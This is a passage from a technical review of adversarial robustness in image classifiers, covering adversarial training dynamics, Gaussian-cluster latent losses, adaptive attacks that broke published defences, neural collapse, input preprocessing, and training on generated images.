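Training on finer labels can also help. Li and colleagues prove that an ordinary ReLU network becomes optimally robust, up to a constant factor, if it learns to predict an input's cluster instead of only its class, and the predicted cluster then determines the class. For example, a network that must separate animals from vehicles might train on labels such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". Li and colleagues report that finer labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, even with standard training.

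### Tests beyond the simple model

Min and Vidal trained networks with 500 hidden neurons to decide whether an MNIST digit was odd or even, so that each digit formed a natural cluster within its class. Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks increased with p, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary ReLU. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. Networks with a higher p used a more varied set of hidden features, and Min and Vidal suggest that this made them more robust.

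In another test, they used the image network ResNet-152 to extract features from photographs in 256 categories. They grouped the categories arbitrarily into ten classes and trained a network with one hidden layer on the features. A higher p again improved both accuracy and robustness. ResNet-152 was already trained and stayed fixed, so this experiment does not show how the activation function would affect training a deep network.

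In Min and Vidal's 2025 experiments on 20 Gaussian clusters with 2,000 features, a deeper, four-layer ReLU network was still fragile, as were a linear classifier and a network with tanh activation. A two-layer network with p = 3 was nearly optimal. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar cluster structure in the latent features of pretrained networks and uses it to obtain robustness guarantees.

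Averaging across clusters may contribute to the fragility of the networks in Richardson and Weiss's experiments. Their digit datasets have 25 components per class, and their face datasets have one component for every thousand original images. But these components are not orthogonal, and the networks are deep and convolutional, so the theorems do not apply directly.

Averaging also cannot be the only cause. Richardson and Weiss found that a convolutional network was fragile even on their simplest dataset, noisy copies of two faces. Each class has only one cluster, so there is nothing to average within a class. In the orthogonal model with K = 2, the averaging classifier would be as robust as the best possible one, since 1/√K equals √2/2.

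### When the attacker and the learner take turns

Adversarial training can also fail to find a robust classifier when one exists. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) model this training as a game in which an attacker and a learner take turns. The attacker chooses the worst perturbation for the current classifier, and the learner then finds the best classifier for the perturbed data.

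Balcan and colleagues study linear classifiers and an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε. Each feature has mean μⱼ in the + class and −μⱼ in the − class, and the features are independent within each class. The authors call this a symmetric distribution, but only the class means need to mirror each other. A feature can be heavily skewed within each class, so the result also covers many distributions that are not Gaussian.

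A feature is non-robust in this model if the size of its mean is at most the attacker's budget, ε. Suppose a feature has means of +0.1 in the + class and −0.1 in the − class, ε is 0.2, and the current classifier gives the feature a positive weight. The attacker lowers the feature by 0.2 in the + class and raises it by 0.2 in the − class, so the means become −0.1 and +0.1. The learner's best response is a negative or zero weight. If it is negative, the attacker reverses the perturbation, the means become +0.3 and −0.3, and the learner returns to a positive or zero weight.

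This cycle can continue indefinitely. Balcan and colleagues consider data with one robust feature and many non-robust ones that are each weakly related to the label. The learner minimises the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, plus a penalty on large weights. A strong penalty favours spreading weight across many features, including the non-robust ones. With enough non-robust features and a strong enough penalty, the weights never converge. In a simulation with 10,000 training samples, alternating training reached perfect clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy.

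The game does have an equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own. The attacker shifts each non-robust feature by its mean, so that the feature averages zero in both classes and no longer helps the learner. The learner gives these features zero weight, so the attacker gains nothing by shifting them differently. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium has the same classifier, which ignores the same features as the optimal robust classifier for independent Gaussian features.

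The independence assumption matters because, if the noise in a non-robust feature is correlated with the noise in a robust one, the learner can use the non-robust feature to cancel some of the robust feature's noise. The best weight for the non-robust feature may then not be zero.

For a linear classifier, a learner can avoid the cycle by building the attacker's best response into the loss. The worst perturbation always lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), so the learner can minimise

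E[max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|))]

plus the penalty on large weights. Balcan and colleagues prove that this also gives every non-robust feature zero weight. In their simulation, the weights were much more stable than under alternating training.

The failure to converge depends on how far the learner moves in each round. Balcan and colleagues' learner fits the perturbed data completely before the attacker responds, while standard adversarial training usually takes one small step per attack. For a linear classifier, the loss above is convex, so it has no local minima worse than the best solution, and sufficiently small steps should approach that solution. Their theorem therefore shows the risk of fitting a fixed set of adversarial examples too closely, but it does not prove that adversarial training usually cycles. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex, so small steps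 are not guaranteed to reach the best robust solution.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a more favourable result for a simplified version of the architecture behind language models. The model classifies each new input using labelled examples supplied with it. As in Balcan and colleagues' alternative method, the loss includes the effect of the worst attack, here an ℓ2 one. The paper proves that gradient flow can reach the robust Bayes-optimal solution in a two-layer model if training adjusts only the last layer and the parameters stay bounded.

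## Shaping a network's internal features into symmetric Gaussian clusters

Training can influence the distribution of a network's latent features, the numbers it computes just before its final classification layer, though not the distribution of pixels in the photographs it receives. If these features formed tight, matching Gaussian clusters, one for each class, the final layer would receive the kind of data for which Richardson and Weiss proved that the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust. Xiong and colleagues list techniques for learning dense, well-separated latent features among the practical ways to improve robustness.

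Researchers were shaping latent features before they used the technique as a defence. To improve clean accuracy, Dorfer, Kelz and Widmer (2015), in *Deep Linear Discriminant Analysis*, trained a network to produce features with low variance within each class and high variance between classes. Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, used similar clusters to resist attacks and asked where their centres should be.

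### Why the centres should be equally spaced

Suppose there are L equally common classes, and the latent features of each class follow a spherical Gaussian with variance 1. Each boundary then lies halfway between two class centres, as in Richardson and Weiss's theorem for two such classes. Pang and colleagues measure the robustness of the whole arrangement by half the smallest distance between any two centres.

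Moving all the centres outwards would increase every distance, so the comparison needs a fixed scale. Let the centres μ₁, …, μ_L sum to zero, and let none have a squared length above C. The smallest squared distance between two centres cannot exceed the average over all pairs:

min ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² ≤ (1 / (L(L − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖².

Expanding the squares gives

Σ_{i≠j} ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖² = 2L Σᵢ ‖μᵢ‖² − 2‖Σᵢ μᵢ‖².

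The last term is zero because the centres sum to zero, and the first is at most 2L²C. The smallest squared distance is therefore at most 2LC/(L − 1), and half its square root is

√(LC / (2(L − 1))).

An arrangement reaches this limit only if every centre has length √C and every pair is the same distance apart. Three centres then form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron. For C = 100, half the distance between two centres is 7.45 when L = 10 and only falls to 7.07 with 1,000 classes. However, L equally spaced centres require at least L − 1 latent features.

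An algorithm constructs the centres, starting with one at distance 1 along the first axis. It sets the coordinates of each new centre one at a time so that its inner product with every earlier centre is −1/(L − 1), then uses one more coordinate to bring its length to 1. Finally, it multiplies every centre by √C. With three classes and C = 100, this gives (10, 0), (−5, 8.66) and (−5, −8.66), with each pair 17.3 apart.

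### A final layer that training cannot change

An ordinary final layer gives class k the score w_k·z + b_k, where z is the list of latent features. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts the weights w_k and constants b_k together with the rest of the network.

Pang and colleagues replaced this layer in 2018 with one that uses the precomputed centres. For equally common classes, the probability of class k is

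P(k | z) = exp(−½‖z − μ_k‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−½‖z − μⱼ‖²).

The training loss is −log P(y | z) for the correct class y. The centres stay fixed, so training can lower the loss only by changing the layers that compute z.

This loss does not actually force the features to gather around the centres. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that, because all the centres have the same length, the squared terms cancel and leave

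P(k | z) = exp(z·μ_k) / Σⱼ exp(z·μⱼ).

This is an ordinary softmax layer with fixed weights. Its loss is low when a feature vector is closer to the correct centre than to the others, wherever the vector lies. With ten classes and C = 100, a vector only a tenth of the way from the origin to its centre has a loss of about 0.0001, but it is 0.75 from the nearest boundary, compared with 7.45 at the centre.

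### Learned centres and a direct pull inwards

Wan, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification*, also modelled the features as a Gaussian mixture, but let training choose the centres and covariances. Their loss has two parts:

loss = classification loss + λ × (negative log-likelihood of z under its own class's Gaussian).

The second part penalises features far from their class centre, even if the classification is already correct. If every covariance is the identity matrix, this penalty equals the squared distance to the centre, up to constants. An optional margin requires each training image to be closer to its own class centre than to any other by a set proportion.

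Wan and colleagues simplified each class's covariance to one variance per feature, but did not require these variances to match across classes. The clusters can therefore be Gaussian without being symmetric, and a class with a very small variance could have the fragile boundary that Richardson and Weiss described. *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020), a later paper on the same loss, nevertheless argues that the loss produces a symmetric feature space and that this improves robustness.

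In 2019, Pang and colleagues combined fixed centres with a direct pull towards them. They dropped the softmax function during training and used

loss = ½‖z − μ_y‖².

They argued that dense clusters would help with the shortage of samples that Schmidt and colleagues identified, because each feature vector would have many training examples nearby. With 64 latent features, for example, halving the loss shrinks the volume they occupy by a factor of about four billion.

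That argument is weak because squeezing the features together does not add any images. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound also covers algorithms that first map the inputs to dense clusters, so such a map cannot remove the need for more samples, at least in their Gaussian model.

### The robustness each paper claimed

The table below compares each method with an ordinary softmax network under the same attack. All budgets are ℓ∞, given as a share of the pixel range.

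| Method | Dataset and budget | Attack | Robust accuracy, ordinary loss | Robust accuracy, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed centres (2018) | MNIST, 0.20 | Iterative gradient | 0.3% | 97.3% |
| Fixed centres (2018) | CIFAR-10, 0.04 | Iterative gradient | 5.5% | 91.2% |
| Fixed centres (2018) | CIFAR-10, 0.04 | Iterative, aimed at the least likely class | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| Learned Gaussian mixture (2018) | MNIST, 0.30 | One gradient step | 15.1% | 18.4% |
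| Squared distance (2019) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50-step projected gradient descent | 3.6% | 24.8% |

None of the new losses reduced clean accuracy by much. The 2018 fixed-centre network had a clean error of 8.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.1% for the ordinary network, and the squared-distance loss changed clean accuracy by 0.2 points.

Wan and colleagues acknowledged that their network was still vulnerable to adversarial examples, but their main claim was that it could detect them, because the features of attacked images had a low likelihood under the learned mixture. They measured detection by the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the threshold is set so that the detector misses the same share of attacked images as it wrongly flags of normal images. It was 3.1% with their loss and 37.7% with softmax. When the attack also moved the features towards another class's centre, the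 rate with their loss rose only to 4.3%, but this is a weak test because the attack took a single step.

The iterative attack seems to have overstated the robustness of the fixed-centre network. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy under this attack was 91.2% at a budget of 0.04 and still 89.7% at 0.20, a fifth of the pixel range. Yet the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled the same network on nearly every image, with an average distortion of only 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 0.20 allows changes of 51 on that scale. The two attacks measure distortion differently, but many of the small changes Carlini–Wagner found would probably fit within the iterative attack's budget, so the iterative attack evidently missed them.

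### From latent distance to input distance

Even if the features form perfect clusters, the half-distance of 7.45 is a distance between latent features, while the attacker changes pixels. To connect the two, one needs a limit on how much the network stretches small changes. A network has a Lipschitz constant of at most K if every pair of inputs x and x′ satisfies

‖z(x) − z(x′)‖₂ ≤ K‖x − x′‖₂.

If an image's features lie at distance r from the nearest boundary, an attacker must change the image by at least r/K in the ℓ2 norm to move them across it. Without a bound on K, a large r does not guarantee that this change is large.

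On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to (8/255)√3072, or 1.74. For an image whose features lie at their class centre, r = 7.45 guarantees robustness to all such changes only if K is at most 4.3. If K is 100, the guarantee covers ℓ2 changes of up to 0.075, about a third of one brightness level when spread evenly over the image.

The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, which makes such a small K hard to guarantee. If each of 32 layers can stretch a change by at most 10%, the product of their constants is about 21. If each can stretch it by at most 50%, the product is about 430,000. The real network may stretch changes much less than these upper limits, but none of the three losses limits K.

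Scaling up the centres does not improve the guarantee, because doubling every latent distance doubles r but also requires the network to stretch its inputs twice as much. Suppose two images from different classes are an ℓ2 distance D apart and the network maps each exactly to its centre. The centres are 14.9 apart, so K is at least 14.9/D, and the guarantee 7.45/K is at most D/2. Arranging the latent features can therefore help the network use the separation between the images, but cannot increase it.

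### What stronger attacks found

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined 13 published defences, including the squared-distance loss, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), accuracy with the squared-distance loss alone fell from 24% to under 0.5%.

The first tests overstated the network's robustness because its class scores were extremely uneven. The largest was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which is roughly the negative of the squared distance between two cluster centres (222). Such large differences make it hard to optimise the loss that attacks usually increase, so the first attacks missed adversarial examples within the perturbation budget.

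Pang and colleagues report that they adapted their attacks to the new loss, whereas Tramèr and colleagues describe the original attacks as using the standard loss. Pang and colleagues also report that they restarted the attacks several times and saw no further fall in accuracy with up to 200 steps. On either account, all the attacks shared a weakness, so the stable accuracy was not evidence that the network was robust.

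The older losses had already done poorly in the 2019 paper's comparison. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the fixed-centre network from 2018 was at most 1% accurate under a 10-step attack aimed at a chosen wrong class. In the 2018 paper, a similar network had appeared to keep 91% accuracy at a slightly larger limit. A network trained with Wan and colleagues' loss was 4.9% accurate under a 50-step attack.

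Tramèr and colleagues leave open the possibility that some version of the ideas behind these defences might improve robustness, but showing this would require testing the particular defence against a strong attack designed for it.

### Adding adversarial training

The 2019 paper also combined the squared-distance loss with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, at a training budget of 8/255. The training attack either pushed each image towards a chosen wrong class or accepted any wrong answer. The table gives the lower of two accuracies, each measured with a 50-step attack:

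| Training attack | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen wrong class | Softmax | 83.7% | 47.8% | 16.0% |
| Chosen wrong class | Squared distance | 83.0% | 53.5% | 44.7% |
| Any wrong answer | Softmax | 80.9% | 53.9% | 21.5% |
| Any wrong answer | Squared distance | 81.8% | 55.0% | 27.7% |

Adversarial training with the ordinary softmax loss provides nearly all of the robustness at 8/255. The new loss adds only 1.1 points when the training attack is untargeted.

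The measured gains at 16/255 are much larger but less trustworthy, because they come from the same kind of attack that greatly overestimated the robustness of the squared-distance loss on its own. The 44.7% figure is especially doubtful, because the network trained against the other attack was slightly more robust at 8/255 but 17 points less robust at 16/255.

Tramèr and colleagues' figure of under 0.5% is for the loss without adversarial training, so it does not show how much combining the two gains. They did find that many other defences, when combined with adversarial training, were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training did not reliably find adversarial examples against the defended network. This leaves the robustness that adversarial training gives by itself, plus a small improvement at the standard budget that has not been confirmed with a stronger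 attack.

### Ordinary training already produces symmetric clusters

The failure of one loss does not show that symmetric latent clusters are useless, because the loss might not have produced good clusters. Neural collapse provides a better test. In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues found that when ordinary training continues long after a network classifies every training image correctly, its latent features settle into a simple pattern:

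- The features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class centre.
- Measured from their common mean, the centres have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
- The final layer's weights point in the same directions as the centres.
- The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest centre.

With L classes, the cosine of the angle between two centres approaches −1/(L − 1), the same value as in the 2018 construction. Ordinary training therefore approaches the arrangement that is optimal by the half-distance measure, without a special loss. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern in ResNets and transformers.

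Symmetric latent clusters alone do not make a network robust. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested this with two large image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network for 400 epochs (passes through the training images) so that the features had time to collapse into such clusters. They then attacked the training images using projected gradient descent with perturbations of up to 8/255.

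The attack could reduce the accuracy of normally trained networks to 0%, and the attacked images' features no longer formed tight or equally spaced clusters. When Su and colleagues instead aimed the attack at chosen classes, keeping the number of images per class equal, the features moved almost exactly to the centre of the target class.

This is the stretching that prevents a Lipschitz guarantee. On the scale where the centres are 14.9 apart, an attack that moves features from one centre to another changes them by 14.9. The attack changes the image by at most 1.74, so the network must stretch that change by a factor of at least 8.6. To guarantee that features move no more than half the distance between centres, the factor would have to be at most 4.3.

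Adversarially trained networks also collapsed, and their clean and attacked training images formed the same equally spaced arrangement. These networks were far more robust than ordinary ones, but their clusters were looser. A simple classifier that picked the nearest cluster centre was also robust. Symmetry cannot explain the difference in robustness, because both kinds of network had symmetric clusters. Tightness doesn't explain it either, as the less robust networks had the tighter clusters.

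Strong collapse does not seem to be necessary either. Networks trained with TRADES, which Richardson and Weiss also tried, showed much less of it, although they fitted the training data equally well. All these measurements come from training images, and a network's features can be less orderly on new ones. Symmetry is still not sufficient, because the ordinary networks failed even on the images where the pattern was strongest.

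Su and colleagues also measured the features at intermediate layers. In ordinary networks, attacked images still formed partial clusters in the early layers, and assigning each image to the nearest class centre classified many of them correctly. The clusters disappeared in later layers, which suggests that the effect of the perturbation grows as it passes through the network. But the attacks targeted the full network's output, so an attack on the early-layer classifier might succeed more often.

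### Newer work on clusters and distances

Tight clusters may also make it harder to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as images from classes absent from the training data. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) studies this problem for centre loss, which pulls features towards learned centres, much like the second part of Wan and colleagues' loss. If this pull also draws the classes close together, an unfamiliar input that falls between two centres can look as normal as a familiar one. The argument does not concern adversarial examples, and fixed centres would keep the classes apart. Still, it suggests that Wan and colleagues' detector may not work as well on every kind of abnormal input.

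Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, returns to the idea of classifying by distance. The paper compares an ordinary final layer, which scores classes by inner products, with one that scores them by ℓ2 distance to a centre. For a feature change e of a given size, the relative change in an inner-product score can be as large as

‖e‖ / (‖z‖ · |cos θ|),

where θ is the angle between z and the class's weights. In an ImageNet network, the average angle for the correct class was 66.8 degrees, which gives 2.5‖e‖/‖z‖. For a distance-based network with an average angle of 74.3 degrees, the relative change is at most about 1.04‖e‖/‖z‖. Wang concludes that distance-based classifiers are less sensitive to attacks, but also worse at picking up real differences between classes.

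A smaller relative change in each score does not by itself make the predicted class more stable. For example, when all the centres have the same length, scoring by distance and scoring by inner product always give the same prediction, even though the relative changes in their scores differ. The analysis also assumes that e has the same size in both networks, so it does not account for how far an attacker can move the features in each one.

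Wang also reports that a distance-based network kept high accuracy under small ℓ∞ attacks without adversarial training. This resembles the first results for the squared-distance loss, so it needs testing with attacks designed for distance-based scores before it can count as strong evidence. Su and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because in ordinary networks the attacked features land near the wrong centre, where a distance rule would make the same mistake.

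Wang's method combines class centres kept as a running average over the whole dataset with centres computed from each batch. Wang warns that standard attacks would make the method look more secure than it is, and tests it with a combination of attacks on several substitute models. In that test, the method makes existing networks more robust with only brief extra training of the classifier, but those networks had already undergone adversarial training.

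## Changing the inputs or the training set

Researchers have also tried to improve robustness by changing the images rather than the latent features. What a good result proves depends on where in the process the change happens:

| Change | What happens at test time | What high robust accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|
| Record all data differently | The recording process converts the image, then the attacker alters the result | The new kind of data is easier to defend |
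| Preprocess the inputs | The attacker alters the original image, then the defender converts it | The conversion and the network together resist attacks on the original data |
| Change only the training set | The attacker alters the original image, and nobody converts it | The network resists attacks on the original data |

Ding and colleagues' saturation experiments belong in the first row. Their gains would help in practice only if an attacker could alter the stored file but not the scene or the original photograph. Izmailov and colleagues' feature removal is a form of preprocessing, and AVmixup changes only the training set.

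For a given perturbation budget, the data distribution limits the robust accuracy that any classifier can reach. Only changing how the inputs are recorded can raise this limit, because it alters the distances between inputs while the budget stays the same. A preprocessing step followed by a network is still a classifier of the original images, so it cannot exceed the limit, and a new training set doesn't change the limit. Preprocessing and new training data can still help if the classifier is vulnerable because it had too few training samples or because its training method missed a robust solution.

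### Saturation as a preprocessing step

Ding and colleagues deliberately left preprocessing defences out of their study, and their saturation formula shows why the gains from saturated data may not carry over to them. At saturation level 16, a mid-grey pixel (0.5) stays at 0.5. If an attacker brightens it by 8/255, or about 0.03, before saturation, it becomes 0.85, a change of 0.35, which is about eleven times the attacker's change. If the pixel starts 4/255 below mid-grey, the same attack moves its saturated value from 0.18 to 0.82, about 21 times the attacker's change.

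The network trained on saturated photographs learned to withstand changes of 0.03 after saturation, so its robust accuracy of about 79% does not guarantee that it can withstand changes of 0.65.

Saturation also shrinks some changes. Brightening a pixel from 0.90 to 0.93 changes its saturated value by only 0.005. If pixel values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, these reductions cancel out the increases near mid-grey, so brightening every pixel by ε still raises the average saturated value by almost exactly ε. Saturation therefore gives the attacker more influence over pixels near mid-grey and less over the rest. The defender benefits if few pixels are near mid-grey, as in MNIST, but CIFAR-10 has many.

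### Rounding and cleaning the inputs

The same calculation applies to defences that discretise the input by rounding each value to one of a few levels. Suppose there are five levels, spaced 0.25 apart. An attacker who brightens every pixel by 0.03 pushes about 12% of evenly spread values up to the next level. Each of these rises by 0.25 and the others do not change, so the average rise is again 0.03.

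Discretisation can also make a classifier seem more robust than it is by weakening gradient-based attacks. The output of a rounding step changes only at the thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can instead use the gradient of a smooth function that approximates it.

In later evaluations, discretisation worked much better on nearly binary images of digits than on photographs, such as the CIFAR-10 images that one defence reduced to 50 colours.

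Defences that use a generative model to clean the input have a similar record. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) reports that adaptive attacks, which target a particular defence, broke most of these defences. RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or an optimisation loop at test time. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that adaptive attacks often break such defences and that testing them properly takes a lot of computation.

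### A training set made from robust features

Ilyas and colleagues changed only the training set, to test whether standard training would produce a robust classifier if robust features were the only useful ones in the data. Nobody can list the robust features of a photograph, so they used the latent features of an adversarially trained network in their place.

For each CIFAR-10 training image x with label y, they picked another training image at random and adjusted it by gradient descent to solve

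min over x_r of ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂,

where g maps an image to the robust network's latent features. After 1,000 steps, they gave the adjusted image x_r the label y. The starting image was chosen without regard to y, so features that the robust network ignores should be unrelated to the new label. This assumes that the adjustment leaves those other features alone.

They then trained a new network on the adjusted images with standard training and tested it on ordinary test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure using the latent features of a normally trained network. The attacks used ℓ2 budgets:

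| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.25 | Robust accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images built from robust features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images built from a normal network's features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Stronger attacks (projected gradient descent with up to 2,500 steps and Carlini–Wagner) lowered accuracy by no more than two points. New networks with a different architecture gave the same results, so the images did not merely encode the original network's weights.

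The experiment shows that standard training can produce some robustness on suitable data. It does not remove the need for adversarial training, because building the images required an adversarially trained network. The classifier trained on those images also lacked much of that network's robustness.

At a budget of 0.25, Ilyas and colleagues found that the new network had a robust accuracy of 77.3% on its own training images, 62.5% on test images adjusted in the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test images. The 14-point drop between the two test sets directly measures how much of the robustness on altered data failed to carry over to the original data.

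### Objections to the non-robust feature account

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features alone are enough for classification. They perturbed each training image, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, to make a standard network predict another class. They then labelled the image with that class, so the labels look wrong to a person.

Networks trained on this set with randomly chosen new classes were still 63.3% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Accuracy was 43.7% when the new class was always the next one in a fixed order, so that every cat was labelled "deer".

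Gabriel Goh objected in 2019 that the perturbations also change robust features slightly. He found that a classifier could get a small amount of test accuracy from this leakage in the random-label version. Leakage is a less plausible explanation for the fixed-order version, where a network that relied on robust features would label cats as deer, for example. The trained network made this kind of shifted prediction on only 16.2% of test images.

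Goh also pointed out a problem with the definition of a non-robust feature. Adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one gives a combination that predicts the class but fails under attack, so it counts as non-robust even though its fragile part contains no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but reply that networks trained on the perturbed images could not have learned to classify ordinary images if the perturbations had changed only useless features.

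Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not exploit useful features, so a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues agree that adversarial examples can have other causes, but claim that useful non-robust features are enough to make a classifier vulnerable unless training discourages their use. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks, which fits their view that transfer happens when networks learn the same non-robust features.

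Ilyas and colleagues also connect their account to Schmidt and colleagues' result on sample complexity. If robust training discards non-robust features, each image provides less usable information, so training should need more images.

### When robustness carries over from generated images

Generative models can supply those images cheaply. Sehwag and colleagues asked when robustness on generated images carries over to real ones. They define the average robustness of a classifier h on a distribution D as

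Rob(h, D) = E[distance from x to the nearest input that h does not label y],

where y is the correct label of x. If the real distribution D and the generated distribution D̃ have the same class frequencies, then

|Rob(h, D̃) − Rob(h, D)| ≤ E_y[W(D_y, D̃_y)].

Here D_y and D̃_y are the real and generated images of class y, and W is the Wasserstein distance between them. This is the smallest average distance the generated images would have to move to match the real distribution.

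The bound follows from pairing each real image with a generated image of the same class. If the two images are s apart and the generated image is r away from the nearest error, the real image is at most r + s away from that error. The same holds in reverse, so their distances to the nearest error differ by at most s. Averaging over the best pairing gives the bound.

For example, if a classifier's average robustness is 1.0 on generated images and the distance between the distributions is 0.3, its average robustness on real images is at least 0.7. Generating more images cannot reduce the 0.3, which depends on the quality of the generator. The bound applies to average robustness, so it does not guarantee any particular robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget.

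The Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate from samples, so Sehwag and colleagues use a substitute called ARC. They train a network to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbs both. As the allowed perturbation grows, the network's accuracy falls towards 50%, and ARC is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line. Without an attacker, even a four-layer network could tell real images from generated ones almost perfectly for every generator, so ordinary detection was useless for comparing generators.

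To test ARC, they generated a million images from each of seven models, adversarially trained a network on each set alone, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. The following results include the best and worst generators:

| Training images | ARC | Robust accuracy on real test images |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real images | – | 48.7% |
| 1 million from a diffusion model | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| 1 million from StyleGAN | 0.32 | 45.0% |
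| 1 million from WGAN-ALP | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| 1 million from DiffBigGAN | 1.55 | 32.4% |

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The other three are generative adversarial networks, which are trained to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. ARC ranked all seven generators correctly, while the usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance, did not. ARC is only a partial test of the theory. The Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC, so a high ARC proves that the distributions are far apart, but they may also be far apart when ARC is low.

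The network trained only on diffusion-generated images was more robust on real images than the one trained on real images, even though the diffusion model had learned from CIFAR-10's training images. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, fitting a generator and then training on its output could not beat the lower bound, because the whole procedure is still an algorithm that uses the original samples. The gain on real images suggests that adversarial training had not extracted everything useful from the original images, or that the generator's design adds helpful assumptions about what images look like.

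### How much generated images have added

Sehwag and colleagues then trained on equal numbers of real and generated images in each batch. With a 34-layer wide residual network, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ∞ version of AutoAttack rose from 53.1% to 60.6%, and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.0%. Using StyleGAN images instead lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 52.5%, so the source of the images mattered more than the number of images.

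The gains were smaller on other datasets. At a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy rose by 3.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 on CelebA. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it rose by only 0.3 points at a budget of 2/255.

Later researchers used far more images. Huang and colleagues compare CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

| Generated images | Network | Training epochs | Robust accuracy |
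|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wide residual, 34 layers | 200 | 55.3% |
| 1 million | Wide residual, 28 layers | 400 | 63.4% |
| 20 million | Wide residual, 28 layers | 2,400 | 67.3% |
| 50 million | Wide residual, 70 layers | 2,000 | 70.7% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 2,000 | 71.3% |
| 50 million, plus diffusion features | Vision transformer | 2,000 | 72.0% |

The last row shows Huang and colleagues' own method. During adversarial training, it rewards the classifier when its latent features for attacked images resemble the diffusion model's. This added 0.7 points with 50 million generated images and 2.4 points in a network trained without generated images.

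*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) has the highest reported accuracy under AutoAttack, 73.7%, which is about three points above the previous best. Its network trained on 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the number in the original training set. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review published in October 2026, still describes the result as the state of the art for robustness measured by attacks.

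The total gain over the first row of the table is about 18 points. About 12 of these came with the first 20 million generated images, on networks of similar size. The other six came from a combination of more images, larger or different networks and more computing power. The 12-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of the images, because training also became much longer. In a better-controlled comparison, Sehwag and colleagues attribute 7.5 points to generated images.

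Further gains appear to require far more computation. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, the 2024 network used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and the scaling law fitted in the same work predicts a plateau at about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that plateau would take around 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many.

Part of the remaining error may come from the attacked images rather than the network. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that their network misclassified, and people also failed to classify many of them. Some of the allowed perturbations evidently make the original label invalid, so 100% robust accuracy is not a sensible target on this benchmark.

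It is also unclear why generated images help so much. Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality, the usual explanation, is the most important factor. They cite earlier work which found that images from diffusion models are easier to classify than real ones. In their measurements, a network trained with generated images needed 11 directions in its latent features to keep 99% of its clean accuracy, while one trained without them needed 14. Generated images may therefore help partly because their distribution is simpler.

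### Features that several classes share

Generated images also reduce robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images drops late in adversarial training while the training loss keeps decreasing. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) links this drop to the loss of features that several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks.

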